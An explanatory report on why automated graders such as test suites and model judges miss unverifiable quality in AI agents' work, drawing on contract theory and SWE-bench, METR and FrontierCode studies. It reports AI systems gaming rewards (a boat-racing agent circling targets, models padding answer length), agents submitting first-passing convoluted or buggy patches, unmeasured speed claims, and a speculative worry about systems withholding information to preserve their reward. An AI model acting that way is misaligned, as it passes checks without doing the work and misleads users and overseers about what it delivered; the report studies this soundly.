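# Observable but unverifiable quality in AI agent work, and the limits of automated graders

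## What observable and verifiable mean when an AI agent does the work

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how people design agreements when some of them know things that others do not and nobody can foresee everything. It distinguishes between observable and verifiable quality. A quality of work is *observable* if both the person who commissioned the work and the one who did it can see and judge it. It is *verifiable* if someone can also prove it, at an acceptable cost, to a third party who enforces the terms. In most of the economic literature this third party, the *enforcer*, is a court. For AI agents, meaning language models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, the enforcer is often an automated grader, a program such as a test suite that scores the finished work.

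Suppose a user who maintains a tennis club's booking system asks a coding agent to add a button that exports the member list to a spreadsheet. The project already has tests, small programs that run the code and compare the result with the correct one, and the user adds a few for the export. The agent hands over its changes, the *deliverable*, and every test passes. Then the user opens the code and sees at once that it is convoluted. The agent wrote a second function for formatting dates although the project already had one. The export runs through four layers of helper functions that each do almost nothing, and adding a column later will require edits in five places. Most competent programmers would see the same problems, but an enforcer who relies on the tests will find that the user got exactly what the terms promised.

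We can verify that the file has the right columns and one row per member, since anyone can run the tests and get the same answer. The code's convolutedness is observable, because the user can see it and the agent can list much the same faults if asked to review its own changes. This report calls quality that is observable but not verifiable *unverifiable quality*. The agent also assumed that the system stores its dates in a particular time zone, without opening the settings file that would have confirmed it. Only the agent's side has a record of this, and a user who reads the code sees a plausible line and no sign of a guess. This is *hidden quality*, which neither the tests nor the user can judge.

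Textbooks often treat unobservable and unverifiable actions as one category. CORE's *Contracts, principals, and agents*, a chapter of an introductory economics course, defines a hidden action as one that cannot be observed or that a court cannot verify. The difference hardly matters to an employer who is going to court, but it matters to the user of an AI agent because the remedies differ. The user needs to find out that the agent guessed the time zone without checking it, and the log of the agent's steps might show this. The user already knows enough about the convoluted code, but needs a way to put that knowledge to use. An action can also move from one level to another. Reading the log makes the guess observable, and a test with a booking just before midnight would make its consequences verifiable.

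### Where the distinction comes from

The distinction grew out of Grossman and Hart's (1986) attempt, in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, to explain why one company would buy another instead of signing a contract with it. In their model, two managers sign a contract, and soon afterwards each makes an investment that serves the relationship, such as effort spent on setting up a well-functioning firm. Each manager sees what the other has done, but a court cannot verify it, so the contract cannot depend on it. The contract can settle only who owns which assets, and therefore who decides the matters it leaves open. Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1992), in *Renegotiation-Proof Implementation and Time Preferences*, believed that Grossman and Hart's paper was the first to separate verifiable from observable information.

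The assumption that the two managers know the same things throughout is strong but useful, because it means that nobody in the model loses out through ignorance. They even bargain efficiently once the facts are known. The loss arises earlier, because each manager anticipates the bargaining when choosing an investment and so chooses badly. The difficulty, as Moore and Hart (1988) put it in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, is that the parties may be unable to describe the possible circumstances precisely enough for a court to tell afterwards which of them came about.

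A contract that names the quality can't rely on the parties to report it honestly, because each has a stake in the answer. Suppose the user promises a human programmer (the *worker*, as distinct from the AI agent) a bonus *b* for clear code, and that writing clear code takes the worker extra time and trouble, valued at *c*. After delivery, both know whether the code is clear. But the user wants to keep the bonus and the worker wants to receive it, so the user will call the code convoluted and the worker will call it clear, whatever the truth. An enforcer who has only their word hears the same two statements whether or not the code is clear, and so can't tell which is true.

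Let *h* be the probability that the enforcer finds for the worker when the code is clear, and *l* the probability of the same finding when it is convoluted. By writing clear code the worker gains *b*(*h* − *l*) in expected pay, and a worker who cares only about money will take the trouble only if

*b*(*h* − *l*) > *c*.

If the only evidence is the parties' word, *h* equals *l*, the left side is zero, and no bonus helps, however large. Economists have devised reporting schemes that can, in theory, get two informed parties to reveal the truth. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, points out that people who call something "observable but nonverifiable" tacitly assume such schemes away.

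### Why a quality that both sides can see may be unverifiable

Often nobody can describe the quality in advance. Grossman and Hart give the example of a power station that burns coal from the mine next door. The boiler works badly on impure coal, but coal can be impure in too many ways for the contract to cover them all. Later it becomes clear that the impurity that matters is, say, ash. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) points out that the mine may by then be within its rights to deliver coal full of ash. The parties can write a new agreement about ash once they know it matters. The user of the coding agent also learns too late what to specify. The user can now add an automated check that rejects a second function for formatting dates, but it comes too late for the export, and the next deliverable may well be convoluted in some other way.

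Evidence also costs money. Scott and Triantis (2005), in *Harnessing Litigation by Contract Design*, report that economic theory usually calls a fact nonverifiable when proving it to a court costs more than the proof is worth to the contract. If the export cost the user five dollars and an outside expert would charge a hundred to read the code and write an opinion, the convoluted code is unverifiable in this sense, even if the expert would certainly get it right, because the job is too small to justify the fee.

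The enforcers can also make quality harder to verify. Tirole asks why governments grant patents, which create monopolies, when they could pay each inventor a prize equal to the social value of the invention. Part of the answer is that people do not trust a judge to set the prize, since the judge might be incompetent, have little reason to become informed, or collude with one of the sides. With code, even experienced and honest judges may disagree. Two programmers may read the export, and one may call the layers of helper functions needless while the other calls them prudent. Tirole is concerned with judges who err or collude, but honest disagreement affects the worker in much the same way. The verdict depends less on the work, so *h* and *l* move closer together.

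Finally, the party being judged may be able to produce the evidence without producing the quality. Scott and Triantis mention the teacher who teaches to the test and the party who fabricates evidence. If the user limits the length of functions to keep code readable, an agent can comply by splitting one long function into nine short ones that make sense only together. Function length is easy to measure exactly, and every enforcer will agree on the result, but it no longer shows whether the code is readable. Scott and Triantis see some advantage in vague terms here, because someone who does not know which evidence the court will weigh finds it harder to prepare that evidence and, by comparison, easier to do the work.

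### A matter of cost and degree

The inequality above suggests that verifiability is a matter of degree. Suppose clear code costs the worker an extra 30 and the bonus is 100. If a reviewer is right nine times in ten, whether the code is clear or convoluted, writing clear code raises the worker's expected bonus by 80, well above the extra cost. If a grader instead accepts 80 percent of clear code and 60 percent of convoluted code, writing clear code raises the expected bonus by only 20, and the worker will not bother. Because this grader still accepts clear code more often, a bonus of more than 150 would restore the incentive, though larger stakes also give people more reason to tamper with the evidence.

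Scott and Triantis argue that the distinction between observable and verifiable is less simple than some economists assume. Commercial contracts are full of vague terms such as "reasonable effort" and "merchantable quality", although theory predicts that firms will avoid them because nobody can verify them. Courts handle these terms by using proxies. A court may look at profits instead of measuring effort directly, or at market prices or audited accounts in place of a firm's true costs. For Scott and Triantis, the real choice is therefore who picks the proxy and when. A contract for a widget that weighs ten pounds is a *rule*, because the parties fix the proxy in advance, while a contract for a widget of merchantable quality is a *standard*, because it leaves the court to decide later what counts as evidence.

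Automated graders can also apply either rules or standards. A test is a rule, while an instruction to a *model judge*, a language model used as a grader, to mark code for maintainability is a standard. A model judge reads code for a small fraction of what an expert charges, so it can make a quality affordable to verify. By itself, it does less to address disagreement or manipulation. Applying Scott and Triantis's argument to automated graders also calls for caution because their confidence in vague terms rests on litigation, where each side digs up evidence against the other and rules allot the burden of proof, whereas nobody argues the user's case when a test suite grades the work.

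A companion essay, *Incomplete Contracts and the Theory of Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2005), draws a further distinction that fits test suites well. Lawyers call a contract incomplete if it states no obligation for some situation, while economists call it incomplete if it fails to state the *efficient* obligation for each situation. A promise to deliver a blue widget on a fixed date for $10,000 has no gaps, yet it requires delivery even when the widget costs more to make than it is worth. A test suite also has no gaps, in that it returns pass or fail for whatever the agent submits, so it is easy to overlook how incomplete it is in the economist's sense. The convoluted export and a clean one get the same verdict, and the output doesn't show that the tests left anything unchecked.

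### Where automated graders act as enforcers

An *automated grader* is a program that gives a deliverable a score or a pass/fail verdict without a human. It can take the court's place at different stages of an AI agent's development and use, and the stage determines which party faces the incentive.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt to supply the reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a contract, a pair (*a*, *r*) in which *a* is the model's action and *r* assigns a reward to each combination of prompt and output. The reward is an incentive for the model only in the sense that training strengthens whatever scored well. If clear and convoluted exports pass the same tests, they receive the same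 reward, so the reward does not steer training towards the clear one. Graders that learn from human preferences capture some of what people judge on sight, but they also have gaps. The paper gives the example of a model that learns to write long answers because length raises the score, whether or not it helps the reader.

Later, when the agent is at work, a grader may serve as the acceptance check on a deliverable. The model no longer changes, but the check influences what the agent chooses to submit. A coding agent can often run the project's tests, revise until they pass, and submit the first version that passes. The check gives it no reason to tidy the code after that. If a competent human reviewer would reject that version, it is a *false pass*. The user can read the code and reject it without a third party, but a user who has to read everything saves little effort by having a grader.

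The grader may also decide whether anyone gets paid, and in this setting it is most like a court. Suppose the user pays for each completed task, and the terms define "completed" as passing the tests. The incentive then falls on the provider, the company that sells the agent's work. The provider chooses which model to run, how much computing time to allow, and whether to send the code through a second round of cleanup, which costs money and brings in none under these terms. The user's own verdict can't simply replace the grader's, because the provider knows that a user who can refuse to pay has something to gain from calling good code bad.

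One test suite could do all of these jobs. In that case, the convoluted export would not lower the model's reward, get the agent's work rejected or reduce the provider's income, and only the user would be worse off.

### Incomplete contracts and misspecified rewards

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares AI reward functions to contracts. A complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that specifies a reward for every action in every state of the world, would perfectly align a worker's incentives with the employer's aims. Nobody can write such a contract, or its equivalent for an AI system, a reward function that captures everything people value in every situation. In one of the paper's examples, OpenAI rewarded a system with the points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to score highly by circling around the targets without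 ever finishing the race.

They argue that misspecified rewards, like incomplete contracts, are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should ask which imperfect reward works best instead of treating each failure as a slip. They match the causes of misspecified rewards with those of incomplete contracts one by one. The right-hand column below applies each pair to the tennis club's export.

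| Why contracts are incomplete | Why rewards are misspecified | The export feature |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded rationality: nobody can think of every contingency | Bounded rationality, which leads to harmful side effects | No one foresaw a second date function |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | Engineering and design are costly | Writing more checks would take longer than the feature is worth |
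| Non-contractibility: the parties cannot describe a variable, or cannot verify it to the enforcer | Non-implementability: the reward would require solving an open learning problem | No test captures "convoluted" |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward | The developer adds checks as complaints come in |
| The parties leave gaps for a third party to fill in a dispute | Designers leave gaps for a third party to fill | The terms ask for "maintainable" code and a reviewer decides |
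| Strategic behaviour | Adversarial blinding; reward preservation | The developer keeps some tests secret from the agent |

In the last row, adversarial blinding means that designers deliberately withhold information from a system so that it learns something more general. Reward preservation is a more speculative worry, that a system might withhold information to prevent a change it predicts in its reward.

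The row on non-contractibility matters most for unverifiable quality, but its parallel has become dated. In 2018 it was reasonable to say that no known technique could implement a reward for clear code. Today a developer can implement one by asking a model judge for a score and training on it. It is still an open question whether the score tracks what a good programmer would see, and contract theorists have long asked the same kind of question about the enforcer. The row's left-hand entry therefore now describes the problem with AI agents better than its middle entry does.

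Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge a serious difference between AI agents and the workers economists study. Economists assume that a worker arrives with their own interests and needs a reason to put the employer's first. An AI agent draws no wage and has no interests fixed before training, and its designer sets its goal. (Stanczak and colleagues describe a model as implicitly accepting or rejecting its contract, which is hard to take literally because the model had no prior position to bargain from.) Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that incentive theory still applies because the designer sets the *stated* reward, and when that departs from what people value, a system can earn a high reward while serving people badly. They call such systems weakly strategic, a description that doesn't require the system to scheme.

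That answer seems right, but the difference still changes how the theory applies. In the inequality *b*(*h* − *l*) > *c*, the worker's *c* stood for time and trouble. A model in training doesn't dislike effort, so the nearest equivalent is how much rarer clear solutions are than convoluted ones among passing attempts, or how much more computing it takes to reach them. A human programmer might also have written a cleaner export under the same tests because of professional norms that aren't in the contract. An agent has such habits only to the extent that it learned them in training. But a developer who discovers a bad reward can change it and retrain the model, while an employer must get a worker to agree to new terms.

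The provider, by contrast, is a firm with costs, revenues and interests that existed before any particular deal. When its payment depends on a grader's verdict, the economics of incomplete contracts applies to it directly.

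## What software tests enforce and what project maintainers reject

Software offers the best evidence on what automated graders let through, because programmers were already judging each other's work in two ways before AI agents arrived. They run tests on a change, and the project's *maintainers*, the people in charge of it, read the change and decide whether to *merge* it into the project. A change that passes the tests but would fail a maintainer's review is a false pass. Most research on false passes uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks on which AI companies began reporting their models' scores in 2024.

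### How a test-based grader reaches its verdict

Each task in SWE-bench Verified began as a real problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects. Someone described the problem in a report called an *issue*. A programmer then proposed a fix in a *pull request*, a set of changes submitted for review, and the project's maintainers merged it. For the task, the agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix. It returns a *patch*, which lists the lines to add, remove or change.

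OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The second group passes on the old code and should still pass after the fix, which guards against patches that break something else. The agent sees neither group. The grader counts the task as solved only if every test passes, so a patch that fails a single test gets the same verdict as one that does nothing.

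*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The issue asked for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program. The new method accepts only text, so the programmer who wrote the original fix converted the password to text first. The hidden test supplies the password "secret" and checks that it reaches the other program. Yu and colleagues found 25 patches by AI agents that left out the conversion. All of them passed because "secret" is already text, but they would fail on a password stored as a number.

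A passing verdict therefore covers only the inputs that the tests try. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, noticed that the grader runs only the test files that the original fix changed. When they ran every test file in the project, 7.8 percent of the passing patches from three agents failed.

Like the tests for the tennis club's export, the grader misses much of what a maintainer cares about, such as duplicated functions and confusing names, because these don't change what the program does today. The score can also depend on how the agent's patch is extracted. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found that one common extraction method missed some of the agent's changes and lowered certain models' scores by up to 7 percentage points.

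### Maintainers review patches that passed

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, directly compared the grader's results with maintainers' judgments. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one from pytest, a testing tool. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

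METR's per-model counts total 265 patches that had passed the grader. METR also used 31 patches that had failed to check whether the grader was rejecting valid work. These covered 27 issues, and the grader had rejected a valid patch on only one of them. METR therefore assumed in its main analysis that maintainers would reject any patch the grader had rejected.

The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, where their projects normally handle pull requests, and either accepted each one or asked for changes. METR did not tell them who or what wrote each patch, though it concedes that they may sometimes have guessed. Because the maintainers could not run the usual automatic checks on such old versions of the code, METR told them that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. Its agents had not been set up to write proper tests, so METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing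 ones, which made these reviews more lenient than real ones.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches, mixed in with the agents' work, that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68 percent of these. They presumably reject some acceptable AI work too, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. Suppose an agent passes the grader on 60 of 100 issues and the maintainers would merge its patches for 34. The raw gap is 26 percentage points. The adjustment raises the merge rate to 34/0.68, or 50 percent, which reduces the gap to 10 points. The grader's score stays at 60 percent because every human patch passes the tests.

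Across the five models, the raw gap averaged 34.9 percentage points (standard error 2.2) and the adjusted gap 24.2 points (standard error 2.7). These two figures imply that the agents passed the grader on about 58 percent of the issues, while the maintainers would have merged their patches for about 23 percent, or 33 percent after adjustment. The maintainers accepted roughly four in ten of the agents' passing patches, compared with nearly seven in ten of the human ones.

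METR's error bars leave out the uncertainty in the 68 percent. With 47 patches, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 81 percent, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points, still well above zero. The gap also appeared in each project, at 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest. The gap barely changed when METR counted a patch as good enough if the maintainer rated it more than 80 percent of the way to being mergeable.

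METR also expressed the gap in terms of task length. Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeded half the time on tasks that take a human about 50 minutes when the automated grader judged its work, but only on tasks of about 8 minutes when maintainers did. METR considers these estimates less stable than those in the earlier study that introduced the method, because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified vary less in length.

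It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's score, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference is significant only at the 10 percent level. Among models that led the field when they came out, the difference falls to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. In scikit-learn, the merge rate rose faster than the grader's score.

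The agents in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the problems, so it does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is also more than a year old. These limits matter a good deal for predicting how useful agents will be, but less where a grader alone decides on a reward or a payment, because no maintainer then sends the patch back for revision.

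### Three kinds of false pass

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches contained a bug or did not resolve the issue, and some broke other code in the project. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards, which METR recorded as a failure of code quality.

The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better overall than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also judged more of its passing patches functionally wrong. Claude 4 Opus gained few additional merges, but many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models. So code quality can improve between models even though the benchmark's tests do not measure it.

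METR's reasons cover three problems with different remedies. A *missed bug* is a fault that a better test would catch, like the unconverted password in Django. An *unwritten convention* is a rule that the project's members follow and could write down, such as requiring a documented example for every new function. A *judgement call* is a fault that an experienced reader recognises but no test or written rule captures, such as the needless layers of helper functions in the tennis club's export.

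Only judgement calls are unverifiable in the strict sense. An automated check could catch missed bugs and breaches of unwritten conventions if somebody wrote the test or the rule.

METR's data do not cleanly separate missed bugs, conventions and judgement calls. Rejections for bugs and breakages are mostly due to missed bugs, but the "code quality" category combines conventions with judgement calls. The breakdown also shows only the main reason for each rejection, so a patch that is both wrong and convoluted counts as wrong. The code-quality share therefore overstates judgement calls by including conventions, and understates them by leaving out badly written patches that also had bugs. Other studies help to separate the three.

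### Bugs that better tests would catch

Wang and colleagues built a tool that compares an agent's patch with the human fix. A language model reads both and writes tests that pass with one and fail with the other. These tests showed that 29.6 percent of passing patches behaved differently from the human fix. They inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6 percent certainly wrong. From this sample, they estimated that about 11 percent of all passing patches were incorrect.

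In one of their examples, the geometry code of SymPy, a mathematics library, wrongly rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates when a certain setting was off. The human fix corrected how the code recognises imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off, which removed the error but also let the program accept points that really did have imaginary coordinates. A test for such a point exposes the difference. Many of the other differences were harder to judge, because the issue lacked the detail needed to determine which behaviour was right.

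Yu and colleagues went further and searched for gaps in the benchmark's tests. They first traced which lines of the program a fix affects and had a language model write tests to exercise them. Then they had a model write plausible but deliberately wrong patches, and added a test whenever one passed. They strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 tasks this way, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or 19.78 percent. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, and it dropped to fifth place. On a sample from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to the benchmark, the tests needed strengthening about as often.

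These studies suggest that between a tenth and a fifth of passing patches contain a bug that better tests would catch. METR's maintainers rejected about six in ten passing patches, or about four in ten after the adjustment. One can't simply subtract one figure from the other, because the samples differ and a maintainer may spot bugs that generated tests miss. But missed bugs could explain the whole adjusted rejection rate only if they were at least twice as common among METR's patches as Yu and colleagues found. Conventions and judgement calls probably account for a large part of it.

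### When tests reject good work

Each added test checks one more detail, and a good patch may fail because it handles that detail differently. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by loosening any new test that rejected a correct alternative. The benchmark's original tests had no such safeguard. Programmers had written them to check one particular fix, and they sometimes rejected any fix that didn't match it.

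OpenAI had already tried to remove unfair tests when it created SWE-bench Verified. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026 it nevertheless stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, after auditing 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4 percent of the audited tasks, or about 82 tasks, which is 16 percent of the whole benchmark.

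In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required unimportant details. One test for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, imports a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a correct patch that uses a different one fails immediately. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for work that the issue had not requested. For example, one SymPy task describes a single problem, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

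OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks and their solutions during training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of task descriptions or human fixes from memory. An agent that has memorized the answer can pass unfair tests that an equally skilled agent without the memory would fail. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from Django's release notes.

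*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the top score on one public leaderboard had reached 97 percent by September 2026. A system with that score fails only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the roughly 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had found extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. Memorization is one likely explanation, which makes the score weaker evidence of code quality than it appears.

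OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30 percent of the newer benchmark's tasks are also broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the task description specified one space but the hidden test required two.

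The audit also showed that reviewers may disagree about whether a test is adequate. Human reviewers said the most common problem in 9.4 percent of the tasks was tests that let incomplete work through, while a review led by AI agents put the figure at 4.1 percent.

Both kinds of error make a grader a weaker enforcer. In the inequality *b*(*h* − *l*) > *c*, tests that miss bugs raise *l*, the chance that bad work earns the bonus, while tests that require irrelevant details lower *h*, the chance that good work earns it. The false rejections also suggest some caution about METR's gap, because METR assumed that the grader almost never rejected a mergeable patch. When METR corrected for false rejections using its 31 failed patches, the results changed little.

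### Conventions that a project could write down

METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and much smaller study, gives a finer breakdown of what was wrong with agents' code. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects with strict standards, and passed the human-written tests 38 percent of the time (±19 points). METR's staff set aside runs in which the agent had found the human fix online, then reviewed 15 of its patches and judged that none could be merged without changes.

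The table gives the share of patches with each problem, and adds what might have caught it.

| Problem | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed | What might catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% | Better tests |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% | A rule on test coverage, in part |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% | A written rule, in part |
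| Formatting, style or type errors | 73% | 75% | An automatic checker |
| Other quality problems: verbose, brittle, hard to read | 64% | 50% | Often only a reader |

Only four patches passed, so each one moves the right-hand percentages by 25 points and the exact figures mean little. Still, most of the problems with those four involved standards that a project can at least partly write down. Three had formatting, style or type errors, which many projects already check automatically. Two had problems that may be a matter of judgement.

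METR estimated that a human would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, about a third of the time the original maintainers had spent on these tasks. These are rough estimates by people who did not maintain the projects. The human fixes in this study also changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the March 2026 study, and larger changes leave more room for problems.

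The closest thing to a repeat of METR's work with 2026 models is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (*Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026) asked more than 20 open-source maintainers to write tasks for their own projects and specify what would make a solution mergeable. The maintainers divided their criteria into *blockers*, which would make them refuse to merge a patch, and lesser criteria that only affect its score. Tests check some criteria, simple programs check others (such as whether a patch touches files it shouldn't), and a model judge assesses style. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the same rule for a later version of the benchmark.

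Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at the benchmark's release in June 2026, scored 51.8 percent on the full set of 150 tasks and 13.4 percent on the 50 hardest. These are weighted scores on tasks that Cognition chose to be difficult, so they are a poor guide to how often maintainers would merge ordinary work. Stronger models have also come out since. Cognition sells a coding agent and has a commercial interest in how people measure such agents. Still, the results suggest that the problem persisted in models newer than those in METR's sample.

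A convention can look like a judgement call until somebody writes it down. One of the tasks asks for a new function, `LOG_WARNING`, to print every warning in a C++ program. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text as if every line had gone through `LOG_WARNING`, so no test of current behaviour can tell the two versions apart. The maintainer objected because if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING` prints, only the first line would go to the new place. After seeing the problem, the maintainer can easily state the rule that the whole message must go through the function.

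Each task took its maintainer more than 40 hours. The maintainer spent part of that time playing a lazy or dishonest programmer who tries to score well with bad code, and then closing the gaps this exposed. Scott and Triantis's point about cost applies here. Forty hours of rule-writing may make sense for a benchmark that many companies will use, but nobody would spend them on the tennis club's export button. A formatting rule serves the whole project, so the time spent writing it is spread over many jobs, but the rule about multi-line warnings is useful for little beyond the task that prompted it.

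### Judgement calls, and maintainers who disagree

Some faults remain after a project has improved its tests and written down its conventions. Neither METR study measures how many, because the 2026 study does not separate these faults from breaches of convention and the 2025 study has only four passing patches. FrontierCode doesn't show how many remain either. It shows that maintainers can turn much of their judgement into criteria for one task at a time, but they wrote those criteria after seeing the task, and some still need a model judge to apply them.

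Maintainers' own judgments may also be inconsistent. In METR's human baseline, reviewers asked for changes to about a third of 47 human patches, all of which the projects had previously merged. Some of this may be because the reviewers lacked their usual automatic checks, and standards may also have changed since the original merge. The figure doesn't directly measure how often two maintainers disagree, because METR had only one person review each patch. It compares that person's verdict with the project's earlier decision.

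The reviewers' progress ratings are more revealing than their yes-or-no verdicts, which magnify small differences because a minor reservation can turn acceptance into refusal. On average, the reviewers rated the human patches about 90 percent of the way to being mergeable, and they rated around 85 percent of the patches at 80 percent or higher. They broadly agreed with the projects that the patches were good work but differed over the last few improvements, where one would expect judgement calls.

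Suppose a programmer's bonus depended on a verdict like this. The chance of good work being accepted, *h*, would be about 0.68. Even if the reviewer never accepted poor work, the bonus would have to be about one and a half times the cost of doing the job properly before the programmer had a reason to do it properly. If the reviewer accepted 30 percent of poor work, the bonus would have to be more than two and a half times that cost. The real chance of poor work being accepted, *l*, cannot be calculated from METR's figures, because there is no independent record of which of the agents' patches were poor.

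Replacing the test suite with a maintainer is therefore not enough to make the quality verifiable. A maintainer's verdict carries information, as the difference between four in ten and nearly seven in ten shows. But an enforcer who relied on a single verdict would often penalise good work, and the losing side could reasonably say that another maintainer would have decided differently.

### Unneeded code and unmeasured speed

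People often complain that coding agents *over-edit*, changing far more code than they need to. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) checked part of this in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* by undoing each block of changes in a patch separately and rerunning the task's tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. They applied this method to 7,660 successful patches by 18 recent models, including 6,728 patches on SWE-bench Verified, and to the human fixes.

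The size of a patch is a poor guide to whether an agent made unnecessary changes. On SWE-bench Verified, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer, but 61 percent of the extra edits were tests and another 13 percent were documentation, which a maintainer may well welcome. Those tests earn no credit, because the grader resets the test files before it runs. On average, 11 percent of the blocks of actual code were unneeded, a slightly smaller share than in the human patches.

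That favourable comparison depends on the tests, which may not reveal that a block was needed. When the researchers added more checks of the program's behaviour, the human patches did better by 4.5 percentage points. In 89 percent of the cases they could check, the unneeded code changed what the program does, for example by suppressing an error on an input the tests don't cover.

Across the 18 models, grader scores on SWE-bench Verified had almost no relation to the amount of unneeded code. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks, models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. Automatically pruning patches with the tests available to the agent removed about two-thirds of the unneeded blocks, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and 11 percent of the pruned patches no longer solved the task.

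Maintainers can see over-editing, but reading the code seldom shows whether a patch makes a program faster, as claimed. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li et al., 2026) examined 1,262 performance fixes that six coding agents had proposed to 582 open-source projects. Only 11 percent came with a test or benchmark of speed or resource use, yet projects merged 57 percent of the fixes they reached a decision on.

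The researchers ran 30 of the merged fixes themselves. Eighteen delivered the promised improvement, three fell short of it, and nine made no significant difference or made things worse. Fourteen also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests did not cover. The agent's record with the project predicted acceptance better than the evidence in the pull request did. Maintainers gave no reason for 61 percent of rejections, which left rejected agents little to learn from.

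In one merged fix to the scheduling software Cal.com, the agent claimed to have cut a calculation from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. It added a test that allowed 2 seconds, and a maintainer tightened the limit to 1 second. The test would catch a return to the old speed, but it would still pass if the calculation took 700 milliseconds, ten times as long as claimed. The maintainers merged the change 1.1 hours after the agent opened it, and nobody reported repeating the measurement.

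Anyone with the right equipment and enough repeated runs can measure how fast code is, so speed is not a judgement call. Until someone measures it, though, speed is closer to a hidden quality, and a maintainer's approval is weak evidence of it. The METR studies compare tests with human review and treat the reviewer's answer as correct. That is reasonable for readability, but a reviewer may approve slow code just as the tests do.

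Human contributors are not much more rigorous. Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, compared 1,130 performance-related pull requests by agents with the same number by humans. Projects merged 54.4 percent of the agents' pull requests and 73.3 percent of the humans'. Around four-fifths of the pull requests in each group offered some evidence that the change worked. Of these, only 50.9 percent of the agents' and 52.4 percent of the humans' included any measurement of performance.

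## Rubrics and model judges for work without tests

AI agents now produce consulting memos, floor plans, advertisements and research proposals, which nobody can check by running them as they would code. To grade such work automatically, people usually write a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points attached, and have a model judge score it against the rubric.

### From a list of criteria to a score

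An expert in the field writes the task, lists what a good deliverable should contain or avoid, and gives each item a weight. The model judge receives the task, the deliverable and one or more of the criteria. It decides whether the deliverable meets each one, usually adding a sentence or two of explanation, and a program adds up the points. If criterion *i* has weight *w*ᵢ, and the mark *m*ᵢ is 1 when the judge finds the criterion met and 0 when it doesn't, then

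score = (*w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*m*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ).

The judge answers a series of narrow questions about the deliverable rather than assessing it as a whole. The answers are then combined into a verdict using weights the expert set beforehand.

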